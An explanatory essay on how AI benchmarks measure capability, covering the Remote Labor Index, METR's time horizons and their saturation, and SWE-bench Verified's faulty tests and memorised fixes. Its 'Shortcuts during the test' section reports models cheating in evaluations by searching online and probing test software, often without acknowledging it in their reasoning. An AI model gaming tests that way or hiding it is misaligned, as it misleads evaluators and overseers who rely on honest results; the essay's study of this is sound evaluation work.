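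Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 gained little over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks, but considers its Remote Labor Index result enough to establish that it can handle "previously impossible tasks". The pass counts partly support this claim. If both models attempted all 240 projects, Fable 5.2 passed at least 48 that Opus 5.5 failed (99 passes minus 51). But Opus 5.5 might have passed some of those on another attempt or with better tools, so "impossible" is too strong.

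### New models, more effort or better tools

Almost everything except the projects changed between the first paper and the mid-2026 results. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when the project needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs for design, video, audio and 3D work. It ran the models in their developers' own coding agents, with an extra tool for using the screen and mouse. It also added a critic, a second agent that checks the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes until the work passes or the budget runs out.

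The Center says the critic improved results but gives no figure for the gain. It also does not report how an older model did in the new set-up. Earlier results only hint at how much the set-up matters, because the differences are so small that they could easily be chance. GPT-5 passed four projects with a command-line scaffold and two with one that controlled the screen, and GPT-5.2 passed six at medium effort and five at its default setting.

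Comparisons within one round of testing are more informative. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, so most of the gap between their scores of 8.3% and 15.8% probably comes from the model. Fable 5 had three times the budget in dollars, but it also cost more per token, and the Center set both budgets high enough for most projects to finish before reaching the cap.

The rise from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 is the best evidence for the effect of a new model. Extra effort probably doesn't explain it, since Fable 5.1 ran at its highest setting and Fable 5.2 ran at "high", below the "xhigh" setting Anthropic used for it on a coding test. Fable 5.2 might therefore have scored even higher with more effort. Fable 5.1 also did only slightly better in Anthropic's table than Fable 5 did in the Center's tests, so there is no sign that Anthropic's set-up raised scores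 much compared with the Center's.

If Anthropic used the same tools and budgets for both models, the new model accounts for about 1.7 of the 4.8 doublings. The other 3.1 came from some mixture of new models, larger budgets and better tools. The mixture doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what AI could do in November 2026, but it matters to anyone estimating how fast models improve, because the agents of 2025 might have scored well above 2.5% with the later set-up.

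### What 41.3% leaves undone

Fable 5.2 failed 141 of the 240 projects. The projects vary widely in price, so the share of their total value that it completed could be higher or lower than 41.3%. In 2025, for example, Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value.

In the first round, many failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8% (some had more than one problem). One agent made an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, and others drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and interactive charts.

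By mid-2026, some failures took longer to spot. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing at first, but on closer inspection the prongs around the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety published the ring with two other examples of Fable 5's work, an animated advertisement and a floor plan with renderings, and judged that a client would not have accepted any of the three as finished.

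Evidence from November supports this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This does not contradict the 41.3% result, because Hong used different tasks and a different standard.

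Subtle failures also make the successes harder to use. The judges compared the agent's work with a professional's finished version and took 11.4 minutes on average in the first round. A client who hires an agent instead of a professional has nothing to compare the work with, and must work out alone whether it is among the 41% that succeed.

A project's length is a poor predictor of whether AI will fail at it. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models could take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. The Center therefore decided against converting the scores into a time horizon, which assumes that tasks that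 take people longer are also harder for AI.

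## METR's time horizon: when a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. This assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, which was not true of the freelance projects. The assumption mostly holds for METR's own tasks, which are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it reported that the time an expert needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. It attributed this to agents struggling more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. By early 2026 the best models could do so many of METR's longest tasks that METR could no longer tell how good they were.

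### From human times to a horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is

(40 × 60 × 90)^(1/3) = 60 minutes

When METR has no usable human times for a task, perhaps because nobody succeeded, an expert estimates how long it would take a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that this was the case for 29% of the tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study from Berkeley.

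METR then runs the model on every task, usually six or eight times, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also check for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring and for models that ran short of tokens, since a small token budget can shorten a horizon considerably.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve like the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the task's length as the measure of difficulty:

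p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the task's length, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8, which makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, and solve for t:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of four lengths, and a model attempts every task six times.

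| Task length | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Curve with h = 4 hours, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 56 | 93% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 48 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1 hour. Claude Opus 4.6 had a shallower curve, with a β of about 0.6, so its horizons were much further apart, at about 12 hours for 50% and about 70 minutes for 80%.

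The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at a 4-hour horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular 4-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which METR gave a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so a 2-hour task is one that a new hire or a contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much faster.

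### How METR ran out of long tasks

METR's *November 2025 progress report* noted that most tasks in its test suite took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could complete many of them. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

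The new version narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Some other estimates moved a lot, mainly because the tasks had changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%.

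The trend became steeper because the older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer models' rose. The table shows how many days the best models' horizon took to double.

| Models included | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 (with the original estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. It considers the new version better overall.

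The improvement did not last long. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February. After correcting an error in its curve fitting in early March, it put the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported later in the year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their lengths are guesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

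In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The result became a bound because a horizon is the task length at which the success curve falls to 50%. If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the test, and the estimate depends on the assumed steepness of the curve, β. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of 16-hour tasks and the test has nothing longer. The curve reaches 50% at 48 hours if β is 1 and at 100 hours if β is 0.6, as for Opus 4.6, and only longer tasks could show which estimate is right.

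Five tasks are also too few to measure a success rate. A model with an even chance on each would pass at least four of them 19% of the time, while a model with an 80% chance on each would pass three or fewer 26% of the time. Repeated runs add less information than independent ones would, because a model tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and had the success rates that the fitted curves predict.

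The interval for Mythos Preview extends down to 8.5 hours, so "at least 16" is not a strict lower bound. It is better understood as reflecting a limit of the test, which had too few tasks above 16 hours to support a higher estimate.

Some public models got no estimate. A full evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, because it involves about 1,000 runs, frequent restarts when equipment or tasks break, and the manual checks. In May, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. METR says it can't test everything and that readers should not treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A model's absence from the chart is therefore not evidence that it did badly.

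METR added no more models to the old chart after May, but it continued to run shorter evaluations. In June 2026 it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set a bound. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

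By September METR was relying on still fewer tasks. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work with checkable answers, based mainly on one task (speeding up the training of a small language model) and on what Anthropic had told it.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a harder set of tests on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It still rated difficulty by how long a task takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

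Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), while the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025 multiplies it by about three. Most of this apparent acceleration was already present in January. Version 1.1 gave doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between them. It is safer to conclude that growth since 2023 has been faster than the seven-month figure implies, and that it had not clearly slowed by November.

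If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon METR reported for GPT-6 Astra falls inside the intervals it had given for Opus 4.6 in March and Mythos Preview in May. METR therefore could not rule out from the old, saturated tasks that either model already had that horizon.

Models did much worse on work that needs judgment. In one task, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes the contrast to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

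METR had seen signs of this weakness before. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

Two tasks are too few to show how wide the weakness is, and professional evaluation designers are hard to impress with new evaluations. Another scaffold or more attempts might also have produced a useful design. But the results are good evidence that a week-long horizon on checkable tasks does not carry over to every kind of research work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

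### How much the estimates could change

METR has done much of the checking of its own method. In a March 2026 note, METR says the largest uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, which can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The published intervals include this uncertainty but leave out several others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the human times in more detail. The first five rows of the table come from METR and the last two from ErnestScribbler.

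| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error in the curve fitting (which METR did in March) | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, generally within 5% to 10% for others |
| Capping all task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
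| Allowing for random errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for the best models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher |
| Shifting all human times by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times higher or lower |

The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. To show this, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

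A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model had done very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those five tasks, and METR's simple checks for contamination found no sign that the model had memorised them.

Errors in the human times can make a horizon too long or too short. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the best models. But METR also averages only the successful attempts. If two people finish a task in an hour and three others give up after a whole day, the recorded length of one hour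 understates the task's difficulty. The two biases partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much.

Errors in estimating task length matter more as METR adds longer tasks, because timing people on them is so expensive. If METR estimates week-long tasks as accurately as shorter ones, four out of five tasks estimated at 40 hours will actually take people between 10 and 160 hours. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a consistent tendency to guess too high would not.

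The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. But an error that varies with task length could change the trend. For example, METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

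Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve, which lets difficulty rise faster over some task lengths than others. On all 12 of their measures of accuracy, the curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did.

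Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The curve mainly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, at about 4 minutes. Recent models are far above that range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

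Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant to the November results. Their longest tasks were 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If the curve flattens again there, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from two days to two weeks. METR's new tasks are in this range, so a large jump in horizon might reflect a modest gain in ability.

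The relationship between human time and difficulty also varies between fields. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. The paper advises treating a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, because the figure depends on the people used for comparison, the type of task and the mix of attempts.

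Automatic scoring makes horizons longer than they would be if someone judged the work as a whole. METR says its agents performed substantially worse when judged that way. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the models' bug fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If reviewers rejected half of a model's successes at every task length, its success rate would never exceed 50%, and it would have no 50% horizon. The real loss probably varies with task length, but even a smaller one could shorten a horizon by a lot.

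Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison using AI companies' data. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own research work and 41 times as long as those in Google's data. These ratios are rough because he inferred the METR-style horizons from ECI scores and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A horizon from a saturated test can therefore understate what a model can do on well-defined software tasks while greatly overstating what it can do in an ordinary job.

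### Saturation in other benchmarks

Few benchmarks have had as much attention as METR's, but many have saturated. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks, found that 29 had saturated, and tested whether common precautions had slowed saturation.

Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference. This is consistent with METR's experience, where models caught up with the tasks even though about 85% of them are private. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice did not help either, nor did avoiding questions built from templates. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average, which largely explains the difference.

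Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with more questions were also less saturated, which is partly why Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets.

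The finding about test size follows partly from how the saturation index is defined. The index measures the gap between the best and fifth-best scores in standard errors, and a larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap counts as less saturation.

The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, to stop huge test sets from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. The square root of 500 is about 22, which gives an index of 0.77, counted as high saturation. Using all 500 questions would give 0.003, in the lowest category.

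When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29, which could be far lower under a standard calculation of the error.

They also point out that saturation can be good news. If the best models all score near the ceiling of a valid test, they may simply have mastered the task. Saturation is a problem when people still use the test to compare models, or take the top score as the limit of what AI can do.

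They advise benchmark designers to refresh the questions regularly, publish the uncertainty in scores, and decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. METR's enlarged suite was nearly saturated within about a month of its release, so even regular updates may not keep up. More tasks of the same length would have narrowed METR's intervals but would not have shown where the best models start to fail. Longer tasks can show that, but they take much more work to prepare. METR typically collects about four human attempts at each task it times, so one week-long task would take about 160 hours of expert work.

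## SWE-bench Verified: when a score overstates ability

A benchmark understates the best models when it runs out of hard tasks, but it can also overstate them, because a pass shows only that a model's work satisfied the scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI coding, has had both problems.

The strongest argument against treating scores as floors is that a model can pass a task without being able to do it. Barnett and Thiergart reason that completing a task proves a model can do it, but the model may have recalled a published answer, found a way around the task or satisfied tests that check too little. The newest scores could be the least safe to treat as floors, because newer models train on more recent data, which is more likely to contain the answers, and more capable models might find more loopholes.

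### From a third of the tasks to 97%

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, collected reports of problems that developers had since fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The changed code must then pass every one of a set of tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

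Many of these tasks were unfair, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each. It published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

In a sample of 95 tasks that METR studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, passed 30 (32%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, passed 63 (66%). The record on the full benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April. Claude Opus 5 came first with 97.0% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which ran nearly every model in the same simple scaffold. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it is saturated.

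The table shows Vals AI's results for successive Claude Opus models, grouped by how long the fix would take a person. It leaves out the three tasks that would take more than four hours.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194) | 15 to 60 minutes (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 90% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 90% | 79% | 64% |
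| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

### Tests that reject correct fixes

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because many of the tests were faulty. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One task, for example, could be passed only by creating a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features or fixes beyond those described. One report described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

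The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%

Faults of this kind make scores too low. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in Anthropic's tests. If it passed none of the faulty tasks, it solved almost 97% of the sound ones.

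Models have since scored well above 84%. Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that scores would level off well below 100%, and had not been sure that even 93.9% was possible. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated a lower error rate of 5% to 10%, but that also implies a ceiling below Opus 5's score.

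OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may have been solvable. A strong model might pass them by guessing a function's name from the project's naming conventions, fixing neighbouring bugs it wasn't asked to fix, or remembering the original fix.

### Remembered fixes

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks involved changing Django, and its tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the setting had appeared around Django 4.1.

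OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did both when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model remembered. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an estimate from a similar exercise. Experts revealed each problem report piece by piece to models that could not see the code. Every model showed clear signs of remembering more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

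Memory raises a score and faulty tests lower it, but the two also interact. A model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can pass a test that would otherwise have wrongly rejected its correct fix. Memory then removes an error from the score, but it also raises the score without any improvement in programming. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

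However, models sometimes fail to fix bugs even when the solutions were probably in their training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 such bugs that all ten leading submissions failed to fix. The most common reason, in 16 cases, was that the models looked for the bug in the wrong place.

Some tasks include the answer in their text, so even a model that has never seen them before can find it there. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which 32.67% of successful fixes were for problems whose report or comments contained the solution.

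### How much memory adds

Wu and colleagues estimated the effect by looking for tasks whose fixes were probably absent from the training data. They first gave each model the start of distinctive pieces of a project's code and checked whether it could complete them exactly. Exact completions suggest that the model trained on the project. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. The method worked well on three open models with known training data.

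For most of the leading submissions as of October 2025, only 174 of the 500 tasks passed this filter. The top ten submissions scored between 5.2% and 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on those tasks than on the full set. The best submission's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

On tasks that take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by 20% or more. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 25 such tasks remained, so one extra success would have raised a score by four points. Most of the ten scores also came from closely related models on the same tasks, so their agreement adds little evidence.

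The overall drop was 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for one from 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark reflected real improvement despite the contamination. Their data end before scores rose from about 80% to 97%, so they cannot show whether the effect stayed small.

Chen and colleagues instead disguised each project without changing what its code does, by rewording the problem report, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the bug. Django's "QuerySet", for instance, might become "LedgerSuite". If a model relies on memory, the disguise should lower its score on old tasks but not on new ones.

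| Tasks | Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| The 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memory | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| 110 tasks newer than the model | GPT-5.4-mini | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The results match that prediction. Renaming had the largest effect, and the models made up for it mainly by exploring more. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions in the disguised project and 37 in the original, but submitted the same fix both times.

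The comparison with new tasks is less decisive than the identical scores suggest. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on the old tasks. It solved only 19 of the new ones, so losing a quarter would have meant four or five fewer, and random variation could mask a drop that small. It is also debatable whether everything the disguise removed was cheating. A programmer who knows Django well finds bugs in it faster, which is a real skill for anyone who works on Django, though it doesn't carry over to a company's private code.

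Chen and colleagues' scores were also low to begin with. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% in their tests and 73.0% in Vals AI's. Both teams used the scaffold mini-SWE-agent, but Vals AI's runs used about 26 times as many tokens per task. The difference between the two scores is more than twice the effect of the disguise, so a contaminated score can still be well below what a model can do with better elicitation.

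### Shortcuts during the test

A model can also find the answer while it is working on a problem. Each project in SWE-bench stores a history of its changes, which includes the human fix unless testers remove the later part. Epoch AI deletes that part and blocks internet access. Vals AI mentions neither precaution in its description of its method.

Shortcuts are common in other tests too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 blog post, reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. AISI counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Common examples were searching online for solutions and probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there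 were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, which is evidence against the idea that this error automatically grows with ability.

An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI's staff read the records of the runs behind every ability score it publishes, and they know of no successful cheating in those results. For its study of cheating, AISI also had a second AI model read each run and flag suspicious actions. Asking the models was unreliable because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI acknowledges that its checks take time, can miss cases and may become less effective as models improve. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and AISI says it significantly affected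 METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

If evaluators count every run that used a shortcut as a failure, the corrected score is a lower bound again, at least for the cases they catch. It may be too low, because some models that took a shortcut could have solved the task properly.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of harder tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Many had tests that were too strict, as before. But for 9.4% of the tasks, the fault reviewers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Scores can therefore exceed 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, and the best score had already risen from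 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The strict tests may also help explain why larger token budgets stopped raising SWE-Bench Pro scores in AISI's experiment.

Even tests that check the right behaviour do not check the quality of the code. METR hired four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the source of the earlier finding that maintainers rejected half of the passing fixes. The four reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

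The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR used this rate to measure how inconsistent such decisions are, and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's code on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate was 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of tasks with acceptable code averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not fix the reported problem. The gap seemed to widen over time, but the trend was not significant at the 5% level and became weaker when METR included only record-setting models.

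The size of the gap depends on the adjustment, which assumes that inconsistent reviewing reduces the acceptance rates of human and AI code by the same proportion. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the gap look larger than it is. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models.

METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The test score overstated how often these agents produced acceptable code at the first attempt, but it is unknown how often they could have produced it after a round of comments.

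### Two meanings of "floor"

A single-try score can also overstate how dependable a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that the best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when answers had to be consistently right. They call the consistency score a "reliability floor" and the single-try score, or the best of several tries, a "capability ceiling".

A reliability floor is the performance a user can count on every time, while a capability floor also includes what a model does only some of the time. The single-try score is a capability floor, but it can't be a reliability floor, because the share of questions a model gets right every time can't be higher than its average score.

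Weaker models were much less consistent. Across all 18 models in the study, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and favoured those where a failure would look absurd. These figures therefore don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

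### Evidence of real progress

Models can be improving even when their scores are inflated. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but have still driven progress. To tell progress from inflation, researchers need results that models could not have achieved by recalling answers or passing weak tests.

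Two results suggest that most of the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores up to 2025, from about a third of the tasks to nearly 80%, is real. The best models did nearly as well on the tasks that Wu and colleagues considered clean, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted much more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code than of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Acceptance rose less with later models, but their rejected code tended to have less serious faults.

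The evidence on the later rise comes mostly from Anthropic. *SWE-bench*, a web page that summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic used a model to estimate the likelihood that each fix was memorised. Anthropic removed a task from every model's score if any model's fix looked memorised, and concluded that contamination did not explain Mythos Preview's gains.

Screening of this kind looks for copied text, so it can miss a model that remembers how a bug was fixed and writes the same fix in different code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, has a similar limitation. It reports that passing solutions shared about a third to a half of their added lines with the original. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but the paper acknowledges that it does not rule out contamination.

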